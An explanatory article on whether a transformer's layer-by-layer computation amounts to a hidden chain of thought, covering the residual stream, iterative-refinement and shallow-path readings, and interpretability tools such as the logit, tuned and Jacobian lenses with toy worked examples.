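# Can a transformer's layer-by-layer processing be read as a hidden chain of thought?

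## Layers, tokens and written chains of thought

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Nearly all leading models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network that sends the text through a stack of processing stages, called layers, before each prediction. Many models also write out their reasoning in readable text before they answer, but the layers produce no such text. Some researchers think the processing from layer to layer is a second, hidden chain of reasoning that suitable tools can put into words. Others think the layers gradually refine a single guess, or run many calculations side by side.

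### From text to a prediction

The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers called the token's embedding. The model begins by replacing each token in the text with its embedding.

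The embeddings then go through the layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and Kimi K3, another large open model, has 93 according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Each layer produces a new vector at each token position, called the hidden state, which has the same length as the embedding. We write h_0 for the embedding at some position, h_1 for the hidden state there after the first layer, and so on up to h_L after the last.

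Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position it assigns a weight to that position and to each one before it, depending on how well their hidden states match according to criteria that the model learned in training. The weights are positive and add up to one. Attention then passes each of those hidden states through a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the result at position i is

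Σ (over all j ≤ i) weight(i, j) × h(j) × M

where h(j) is the hidden state at position j after the previous layer and M is the learned matrix. The condition j ≤ i means that no position can read from a later one. A layer runs many such operations at once, called attention heads, each with its own weights and its own matrix, and sums their results. One head might fetch the previous word while another fetches the subject of the sentence.

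The second part, called the feed-forward part, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Very roughly, attention can bring a 3 and a 5 together at one position, and the feed-forward part can compute something new from the pair.

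Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l

Here a_l is the output of attention in layer l, and f_l is the output of the feed-forward part, which works on the sum after attention has made its addition. (Both parts also rescale their input first, a detail that changes nothing below.) Applying the equation layer by layer shows that the last hidden state is one long sum, the embedding plus everything that any layer has added at that position:

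h_L = h_0 + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L

The running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A layer can therefore use what any earlier layer added, and may not use what the layer just before it added. For example, layer 40 can read something that layer 10 added even if the 29 layers in between ignored it.

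At the top, the model takes the last hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by the output matrix. This matrix holds one vector per token of the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of token t = exp(score of t) / Σ exp(score of every token)

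The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A forward pass is one run from the embeddings through all the layers to the word scores.

The content of the residual stream changes a good deal during a pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as encoding little more than which token is at that position in the early layers. By the last layer, the output matrix can convert it into a prediction. Hidden states in the middle layers have the same length as the last one, so a researcher can multiply them by the output matrix too. The simplest of the tools known as lenses works this way.

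### The grid of layers and positions

The hidden states of a forward pass form a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) draws the tokens from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. Each cell depends on the cell directly below it and on the cells further left in the row below.

Information can therefore move straight up within a column, or up and to the right when attention carries it to a later position. Every move to the right also goes up a layer, because layer l takes its input from layer l-1. The longest path through the grid is thus L layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt only widens the grid, which gives the model more calculations to run in parallel.

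A transformer layer can't read what higher layers produced, even at earlier positions. For example, the third layer at position 9 can read what the second layer produced at position 5, but not what the fortieth layer produced there. When the model is generating text, the fortieth layer's result already exists, but the lower layers have no connection to it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that every layer at the previous position has finished before the first layer starts on the next one. Leaving out that connection makes training faster, because the whole text is known in advance and the computer can process all positions at the same time.

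Information from the top of a column can return to the bottom layer only by leaving the network as a token. The program appends the token to the text, and the token's embedding becomes the first entry in a new column. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) compares this channel with attention, which carries information from a hidden state to higher layers at later positions. The token carries very little information from the last hidden state to the bottom of the next column. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000) bits, or about 17, while the hidden state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. If "8" was the top candidate and "9" a close second, the bottom layer of the next column receives "8" and nothing about "9". Higher layers in that column may still recover some of the lost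 information through attention.

Some current models depart from this plain design. DeepSeek-V4 uses four parallel residual streams instead of one. Xiong and colleagues list several designs that feed deep hidden states back to lower layers at the next position. A few recent models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* run some of their layers more than once per token.

### Written chains of thought

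In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt to get models to write out their own steps before answering. They called such a series of steps a chain of thought. Developers now train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought without examples in the prompt. Here, "written chain of thought" refers to this text, as distinct from whatever happens in the model's layers.

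The same network makes the same kind of forward pass for a token of reasoning as for a token of the answer, but writing out the reasoning allows more computation to happen in sequence before the answer appears. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat the production of a text as one large circuit made of copies of the transformer, one for each output token. Each copy receives the prompt and the outputs of all the earlier copies. Each written token therefore adds another full pass through the layers, which starts from the result of the previous pass.

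If a model with L layers writes n tokens before its answer, the longest path from the prompt to the answer passes through (n + 1) × L layers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is 61 layers when it answers at once and 6,161 when it writes a hundred tokens first. This is an upper limit, because the model gains sequential steps only if the tokens it writes carry something that the next pass can use. In practice, the program calculates only the new column for each token. Later tokens never change earlier columns, so it can store what attention needs from them.

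For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the written chain as a form of working memory. The model can write an intermediate output there for its lower layers to process again, and a plain transformer has no other place to do this.

### One sum, worked twice

Take a made-up network with six layers and give it the prompt "(3+5)×2 =". Assume that every numeral and every sign is one token.

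In the first version the network writes its steps, and the finished line is "(3+5)×2 = 8×2 = 16". The new tokens are "8", "×", "2", "=" and "16", so the network makes five passes. During the first pass it adds 3 and 5 somewhere in its layers, and the output matrix gives "8" the highest score. The program appends the 8, which then has an embedding at the bottom of the grid, as the 3 and the 5 do. The next three passes produce "×", "2" and the second equals sign. In the fifth pass the column above that equals sign can fetch the 8 and the 2 in its first layer, so only the multiplication remains. The longest route to the answer is 30 layers, and anyone who reads the line can see the 8.

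In the second version the network answers "16" straight away, in a single pass of six layers. One way it could do so is this:

- In layer 1, attention copies the 3 and the 5 to the column above the closing bracket.
- In layer 2, the feed-forward part in that column adds a vector that stands for 8.
- In layer 3, attention carries this vector, together with the 2 and the multiplication sign, to the column above the equals sign.
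- In layer 4, the feed-forward part there adds a vector that stands for 16.
- Layers 5 and 6 change little, and the output matrix gives "16" the highest score.

The 8 was in the residual stream from layer 2 onward, and later layers used it, but it appears in neither the prompt nor the output. A value like this is an intermediate result. It has to appear early enough for the remaining layers to use it. If the 8 had first appeared in layer 6, no layer would have been left to double it, and layers 1 to 5 could not have read it at any position.

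*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a verbal task with the same structure. Given "fast", the model has to produce the opposite with a capital letter, "Slow". The natural intermediate result is a lower-case "slow", which the model never writes.

But the five-line account above is invented, and the answer 16 does not show that anything like it took place, because other computations would produce the same token. The network might have memorized the answer to this sum during training. It might double 3 and 5 in parallel and then add 6 and 10, without ever computing 8. Or the early layers might give higher scores to even numbers of about the right size, with each later layer shifting the scores a little further towards 16.

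When a transformer answers "16" immediately, its layers may first work out the 8 and then use it. The hidden states from bottom to top would then form a latent chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that the right tools could put into words. Alternatively, the layers may refine one running guess or carry out many calculations in parallel, in which case the steps a person reads into them would not be the ones that produced the answer.

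## The argument that layers are reasoning steps

Much of the vocabulary for the idea that a transformer might reason through its layers comes from a training method described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023). The paper contrasts "horizontal" reasoning, in which a model writes one intermediate word after another, with reasoning that happens "'vertically' among the hidden states in different layers". The terms picture the model's processing as a grid, with positions in the text running across and layers running up.

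Deng and colleagues' method starts with a teacher model that writes out its steps, such as 6 + 30 before 36 for 12 × 3. They took one hidden-state vector from each of the teacher's layers, with vectors from higher layers coming from later in the written steps. They trained a student model to produce the answer from these vectors, and then trained another network, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone, one at each of its layers. They then joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on correct answers. With GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers, the combined system got 96% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications right without writing any steps. The same model got 2% right when they trained it only on questions and answers.

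GPT-2 Medium scored 2% with ordinary training and 96% with the special training, so having layers was not enough for it to learn to multiply. The experiment shows that special training can move a written computation into the layers of a pair of networks. It doesn't show that the layers of an ordinary model already work this way, or that the steps stay recognizable, since the last phase of training no longer ties the vectors to the teacher's steps. Deng and colleagues saw this freedom as an advantage, because a model might develop "more efficient, if less human-interpretable, methods of reasoning".

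Yang and colleagues made the claim about ordinary models, writing that language models have an internal chain of thought in the sense that "they sequentially decompose and execute composite tasks layer-by-layer". They argued that when the prompt gives examples of a two-part task, such as finding a word's opposite and capitalizing it, the model picks up the two rules at different depths and then applies them one after the other, also at different depths. The alternative would be a "monolithic" process, in which the model goes straight from no useful output to the finished answer.

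*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) generalizes findings like these into a theory called layer specialization. In this theory, shallow layers process syntax and recall facts, middle layers do the core of the reasoning, and deep layers settle the output, "collectively forming an implicit computational pipeline analogous to an explicit CoT [chain of thought]." According to the survey, a written step takes a full forward pass and produces a token, while a step in the layers takes one layer and produces a hidden state. The number of written steps is limited by how much text the model can process at once, and the number of steps in the layers by how many layers it has.

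The analogy is looser than this suggests. Layers could divide their work in the same way on a sentence that requires no reasoning. A step also doesn't have to take exactly one layer. In the made-up six-layer network that worked out (3+5)×2, an addition and a multiplication took four layers, two of which only moved numbers between positions. Zhu and colleagues also write that each layer is "an implicit reasoning step" and that it works by "progressively optimizing the prediction of the next token". The second description fits the gradual refinement of a guess at least as well as a chain. In another survey, *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) write a little more cautiously that transformers "appear to implement an internal chain-of-thought spread across their depth".

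By 2026, papers were using this vocabulary for a different kind of network, the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times in one forward pass. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, uses "vertical Chain-of-Thought" to mean "recurrently applying a shared-weight Transformer block in latent space", so the vertical steps are rounds of the loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) also describes looped computation as a latent chain of thought, and says that "the model performs iterative refinement in representation space across loops". It therefore treats the two readings, chain of thought and iterative refinement, as one. Results about looped or specially trained networks should therefore be considered separately from results about ordinary ones, even where the papers use the same phrase.

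### The five premises

Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, describes a Qwen model that is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and answers correctly without writing any reasoning first. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer needs two facts joined by a middle term (the spider) that the question does not name. Five things must be true if the model's layers went through a chain of thought that people can read.

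1. Presence: the hidden states encode the intermediate results. Some hidden state has to encode "spider".
2. Order: earlier steps become readable at shallower layers than later steps. "Spider" has to become readable at a shallower layer than "8".
3. Use: later layers compute from the intermediate results. If a researcher replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, the answer should change to "6".
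4. Legibility: a method that does not itself work out the answer can put the intermediate results into words.
5. Coverage: the readable steps account for most of what decides the answer.

Premise 4 needs its condition because the hidden states always contain enough information to work out the intermediate result. A capable program could infer "spider" from the embeddings of "animal", "spins" and "webs" alone. It could therefore find "spider" in the network before the first layer had run, but only because the program had done the reasoning itself. The same problem affects premise 1. A researcher who reports that a hidden state encodes "spider" has shown very little if the decoding method was powerful enough to infer the answer itself.

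Coverage is a matter of degree, and "most" sets no exact threshold. One could test coverage by removing the readable part of the hidden states, or by keeping only that part, and counting how often the model still gives the same answer.

### Three claims of different strength

Presence and use are enough for a modest claim, that hidden multi-step computation happens. In the spider example, the model arrived at "spider" and used it to get 8. Adding order makes the claim more specific: the computation proceeds as a chain, which is the thesis Yang and colleagues defend. Adding legibility and coverage makes it much stronger, because the layers would then hold an interpretable record of the reasoning. Somebody could read the steps from the hidden states and learn why the model answered as it did.

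A reader can accept the modest claim and still be unsure about the strongest one. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* finds compelling evidence that models have a "working memory" for intermediate variables during a forward pass. It rates the Jacobian lens, the tool that puts this memory's contents into words, as useful but limited in practice.

Even the modest claim sometimes fails, because the model skips the intermediate result. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models answered some two-hop questions by associating the question directly with the answer, without representing the intermediate result. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such shortcuts.

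A model can represent an intermediate answer without using it. According to the same survey, Llama-2 models reliably recalled the middle term of a two-hop question but often failed to apply it to the second fact. "Spider" could even become readable ten layers before "8" without contributing to that answer. The words "spins webs" might quickly produce "spider" in one part of the network, while another part slowly retrieves "8" from a memorized link between webs, legs and the number eight. The sequence across layers would look just like a chain of thought, but replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" would leave the answer at 8.

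Later layers can also use earlier results without following the order of a written chain of thought. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers trained to find paths through a tree, a branching diagram. It works by backward chaining, starting at the goal and climbing one level per layer, and it stores several stretches of the path in parallel. Later layers use these stretches, so the computation has several real steps. But the steps that a person would write last come first, and the stretches computed in parallel have no order among themselves.

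A layer can use only results that have already been computed, which guarantees a weak kind of order. The steps may still not follow the order of the written solution, and some problems have more than one written solution. For example, a model can get from "fast" to "Slow" by finding the antonym first ("slow") or by capitalizing first ("Fast"), so Yang and colleagues tracked both intermediate results.

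A chain of thought in a model's layers may work well and still be unreadable. nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The post includes a thought experiment about a network that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotations lose no information, so any chain in GPT-2 would still be there, in the same order and still in use, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. A better lens might undo the rotations, but no lens could find the right word for an intermediate result that has no name in any language. Zhu and colleagues count the freedom to use such results among the advantages of latent reasoning.

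Finally, the readable steps may be real but explain little. Suppose a lens shows "spider" and then "8", and swapping the spider for an ant makes "6" somewhat more likely but leaves "8" as the most likely answer. The model did use "spider" to reach its answer, but most of the support for "8" came from elsewhere, perhaps from a memorized association, so the two words are not the whole explanation. nostalgebraist similarly warned that the logit lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

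### Iterative refinement

The main alternative to the chain-of-thought reading comes from research on residual networks, which predate the transformer. In these image-recognition networks, each block adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer layer does. Researchers found that deleting almost any layer from a trained residual network made little difference. This is hard to explain if each layer builds a new, more abstract description of the image from the previous layer's description, as many researchers had assumed.

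Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggested that a group of successive blocks works on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the others improve it. Let A be the value that a feature is heading for on a given image, and a_k its value after block k. Their condition is that

average over many images of (a_k − A) = 0

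for every block in the group. Early estimates may be far off on a particular image, but they are not too high or too low on average. In a 50-layer network, Greff and colleagues found averages close to zero in three groups of blocks out of four, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

In their account, the network still moves to a new level of description between groups of layers, where the size of its vectors changes. But a transformer's hidden states are all the same size, so nothing in its design marks where refinement stops and a new step begins.

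Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning in terms of the loss, the number that measures how wrong a network's prediction is. If a block adds a small vector F to the hidden state h, then approximately

loss(h + F) = loss(h) + F · g

where g, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training favours a negative value for the last term, so each block tends to push the hidden state towards a lower loss. Their measurements on image networks agreed with this, above all in the upper blocks. Some of the lowest blocks behaved differently. They changed the hidden state drastically, and in some networks removing them ruined the results. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the lower blocks mostly build new representations and the higher ones refine them.

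The formula also helps show where refinement differs from a chain, because the derivation scores each hidden state as if it were the last. Suppose that, given the question about legs, a layer adds a vector that the output matrix maps to "spider". Under this scoring, the layer has made the prediction worse, since the right token is "8". A chain needs steps like this one, which a process that only improved its guess at the output would avoid.

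The logit lens extended the refinement reading to language models. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist typically saw nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses. After the words "model with 175", for example, an early guess was "million", which later layers replaced with a comma. In most cases the middle layers had already narrowed the candidates considerably. In one exception, a passage repeated a phrase containing the rare word "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the repetition, but "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers.

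More recent versions of this reading differ in detail. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call "Guess-then-Refine", in which the top candidates in early layers are mostly very common tokens, and later layers replace them with ones that fit the context. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) proposes that depth mainly sets the number of refinement steps a model applies to a shared state. One of its examples is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Early layers write a cue, and later layers use it to find the word to copy. This is a two-step computation with an intermediate result, so this version of refinement allows for a short chain of steps. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes refinement and specialized circuits as "non-competing"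 hypotheses.

### Shallow paths and broad stages

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had another explanation for why residual networks survive the loss of a layer. If a network has two blocks, f and g, its output for the input x is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

With two blocks, the input can reach the output by skipping both, going through either one, or going through both. That makes four paths, and each additional block doubles the number. A network with 54 blocks has 2^54 paths, about 18 quadrillion, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Veit and colleagues compared the paths to an ensemble, a set of models that make a prediction together by averaging or voting. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, most of the gradient that drives training came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

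One weakness of the comparison is that the paths are not really separate voters. Because g is not linear, its output for x + f(x) does not split neatly into a part due to x and a part due to f(x). A shallow path may also be deep enough for some reasoning. The spider question needs only two facts in sequence, which could easily fit into ten layers. If transformers do rely mostly on short paths, that limits the length of a chain but does not rule out a short one.

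A fourth reading divides the layers into a few broad stages. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposed four, based on a study of GPT-2 and two other families of language models. The early layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of meaning, later layers convert those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice between candidates. The logit lens showed very little progress towards the models' final prediction until about halfway through the layers.

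Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, and they expect particular kinds of token to follow more individual paths through the layers. Their stages are also compatible with the other readings, since features improve step by step in the second stage and the third works like a vote. But the steps in a chain of thought depend on the problem, whereas a two-hop question and a line from a weather report would go through the same four stages because those are a property of the network.

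### What each reading predicts

These readings lead to different expectations about word rank, which is a word's position in the list that a lens produces at each layer, with rank 1 at the top. For the spider question, the relevant curves show how the ranks of the intermediate result, "spider", and the final answer, "8", change with depth.

| Reading | Curve for "spider" | Curve for "8" |
|---|---|---|
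| Ordered chain | Climbs to a peak in the middle layers | Stays low until "spider" has climbed, then overtakes it |
| Iterative refinement | Has no need to climb, but may appear as an early wrong guess | Climbs gradually from early on, past other plausible answers |
| Ensemble of shallow paths | Has no regular peak, and may climb over the same layers as "8" | Climbs in many small steps as layers add their contributions |
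| Broad stages | Appears, if at all, where features of meaning form | Stays low for about half the layers, then climbs quickly |

Several of these curves fit more than one explanation. A gradual climb by "8" fits refinement and an ensemble equally well, and a late, steep climb fits either a chain or broad stages. The most striking pattern is a handoff, in which "spider" peaks and "8" then overtakes it. Yang and colleagues report such handoffs in their two-part tasks. A chain predicts them, but they could also arise in a network with broad stages, where features of meaning come before predictions. Refinement could produce one too, because "spider" is a natural word to follow "the animal that spins webs". Early layers might predict it as the next token, and later layers might correct the prediction to "8".

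A missing peak is also inconclusive. The lens may fail to decode the vector for "spider", or the vector may be at another position. Researchers often plot the curves only for the last token of the prompt, but the model could compute "spider" at the position of the word "webs", and attention could then copy that result, or only the number of legs, to the last token.

Better comparisons can narrow down the explanations. A sentence that mentions the animal that spins webs but asks nothing about it would show how far "spider" rises in rank by association alone. If the model follows a chain, a three-hop question should produce two intermediate peaks in the right order, while broad stages give no reason to expect an extra peak. Even then, rank curves only show what became readable and when. To find out whether "8" came from "spider", a researcher has to change the network's internal representation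 of "spider" and check whether the answer changes.

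## Methods for turning hidden states into words

Premise 4 requires a method that can put intermediate results into words without working out the answer itself. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each turn a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. They differ only in what they do to the hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix. A natural language autoencoder instead gives the hidden state to another language model, which writes a few short paragraphs about it. All of these methods make mistakes, some of which look just like a chain of reasoning or the absence of one.

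### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a hidden state from layer l as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its last hidden state. The formula leaves out everything that the remaining layers would add. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose this lens in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively* because they wanted to know how close a hidden state already was to giving the answer, not what it would become after more processing. Their prompts were short family stories that stop just before a word such as "daughter". In every model they tested, words for family relations had a very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

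nostalgebraist offered two reasons in *interpreting GPT* why such a simple trick works at all. A layer adds to a running sum, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the existing coordinates alone. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither reason guarantees that the coordinates stay the same. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software package, warns that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

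For example, a toy model might have two numbers in each hidden state and three words in its vocabulary. It scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by the word's vector, number by number, and adding the results, with no rescaling. Its early layers represent spiders with the second number, and its later layers move this information to the first. When the early layers identify the animal as a spider, the hidden state is (0, 2). The later layers add (2, −2), so the last hidden state is (2, 0).

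| Word | Vector in the output matrix | Score at the early layer, (0, 2) | Score at the last layer, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| ant | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| eight | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 |

At the early layer, the logit lens gives "ant" a probability of 87%. The hidden state contains the right animal, but the lens reads the wrong part of it, and nothing in the result shows that "ant" is wrong.

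A linear correction fixes the reading. Multiplying the early hidden state (0, 2) by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) gives (2, 0), so "spider" now gets the 87% probability. The same matrix works for other hidden states from that layer. For example, the logit lens maps an early state of (−2, 0) to "eight", but the correction turns it into (0, 2), which decodes to "ant".

In real models the mismatch can be severe. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the more layers separate two hidden states, the more their statistics differ. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. The lens's average probabilities differed from the model's own averages by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By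 the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to learn a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and the vector b_l shifts it. To train them, the researchers ran ordinary text through the model, whose own weights they left unchanged. They adjusted A_l and b_l to make the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the final probabilities p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

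Σ (over all tokens) p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The tuned lens has an advantage for premise 4 over a decoder trained on correct answers. It is trained on the model's own output, so its training doesn't reward it for adding information that the model lacks. It also predicted the final output consistently better than the logit lens, and with much less bias. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's predictions and removed them during a forward pass. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens was relying on features that the model also used.

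The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is a poor target for finding a chain of thought. The intermediate result in a two-hop question is not the next token, so training penalizes the lens for ranking it first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, includes a two-hop prompt with the middle term "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers. "Mars" also appeared in some layers, but ranked lower.

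When the tuned lens shows the answer at an early layer, the model may not have found it yet. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens picks up early hints about what kind of token will come next and then lists the likeliest token of that kind. In the lowest third of the network, they found that the lens's matrix A_l did almost nothing and that its advantage came from the bias b_l, which is the same for every input. Someone who relied on the tuned lens could easily conclude that the model guesses early and then refines its guess, because the lens would give that impression even if the model worked differently.

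### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, but the matrix comes from measuring how hidden states affect the rest of the computation.

Suppose we change one number in the hidden state at position t very slightly. The last hidden state at that position changes a little, and so may the last hidden states at later positions, because attention carries information to them. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The Jacobian lens averages it over many texts:

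J_l = average over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_l h_l))

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to a model's training data. The calculation uses backpropagation but needs no labels or training. In their tests, a lens computed from only ten prompts still beat the other two. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

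The averaging is important because a hidden state can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose that in three prompts out of four, the later layers of the toy model turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), which leads to "spider". In the fourth, a question about legs, they turn the same state into (−2, −2), which leads to the answer, "eight". A Jacobian from the legs prompt alone would give "eight". The average result is (1, −0.5), which gives "spider" a score of 1 and the other two words −0.5 each, so the lens shows "spider" even when the model is about to answer "eight".

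The lens thus lists what a hidden state would lead the model to output in a typical context, now or later. The list can mislead if the state has an unusual effect in the current prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant, the J++-lens, that keeps more of the differences between contexts. This variant sorts the hidden states of each layer into eight clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight with learned weights.

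*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers gave possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is only one prompt, but it shows that the layer at which an intermediate result becomes readable depends on the lens as well as the model.

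The Jacobian lens has weaknesses of its own. In about the lowest third of the network, its lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether an average over so many later layers is too crude to read them. In higher layers, some lists still make no sense to a human reader. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it also doesn't show how the three are connected.

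### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses can show only single tokens. When a model was reading about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". A reader who didn't already know the intermediate result might miss it.

The template lens is one of two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues tried. They chose about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write passages that lead up to each word without using it. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages, then adjusted the average to bring out what distinguishes that word from the others. On 126 multi-step prompts with intermediate results of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the intermediate results got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at each length. But the template lens needs a vocabulary chosen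 in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

The oracle lens trains another model to propose short phrases whose template-like vectors add up to something close to the hidden state. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read a piece of faulty code, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identifies the bug. A phrase like this is much more informative than a list of tokens, but the method requires training two extra models.

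### J-space and the coordinate swap

Researchers can also use a lens to change a hidden state. Multiplying W_U by J_l gives one J-lens vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state at layer l in the direction of a token's vector makes the model more likely to output that token. With the correction matrix from the toy model, the early-layer vectors are (0, 1) for "spider", (−1, 0) for "ant" and (1, −1) for "eight".

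A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. We could therefore build almost any hidden state out of J-lens vectors, in countless ways, which would tell us nothing. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time and only positive amounts of each:

h ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

J-space is the set of points that such a sum can produce exactly. In the toy model with k = 1, it consists of three rays, one in the direction of each word's vector. The state (0, 2) lies on the "spider" ray. The state (1, 2) lies on none of the rays. The nearest point on any of them is (0, 2), so (0, 2) is its J-space component and (1, 0) is left over. In a real model, a search algorithm approximates this component by choosing useful vectors and adjusting their amounts.

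The number 25 comes from a measurement, though Gurnee and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary. As *J-Space* explains, they kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25. (The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "J-space" for the range of layers where the lens works best, which is a different thing.)

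A coordinate swap replaces one concept in a hidden state with another. To exchange "spider" for "ant", a researcher measures how much of each J-lens vector the hidden state contains, swaps the two amounts and puts the result back:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V is the matrix whose columns are the two J-lens vectors, and c contains the amount of each vector in the hidden state. V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the correct amounts even when the vectors are not at right angles, and σ swaps the two amounts. In the toy model, (0, 2) contains 2 of "spider" and 0 of "ant". The swap makes this 0 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", which is (−2, 0), and the later layers turn it into the output "ant". In a real model, the swap changes only the part of the hidden state in the span of these two vectors.

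### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, including two-hop questions, sums, rhyming poems and questions in several languages. For each prompt, they knew which intermediate result the model should compute, always a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and counted a success if that token was among the lens's top k tokens at that position in any layer, for a range of values of k.

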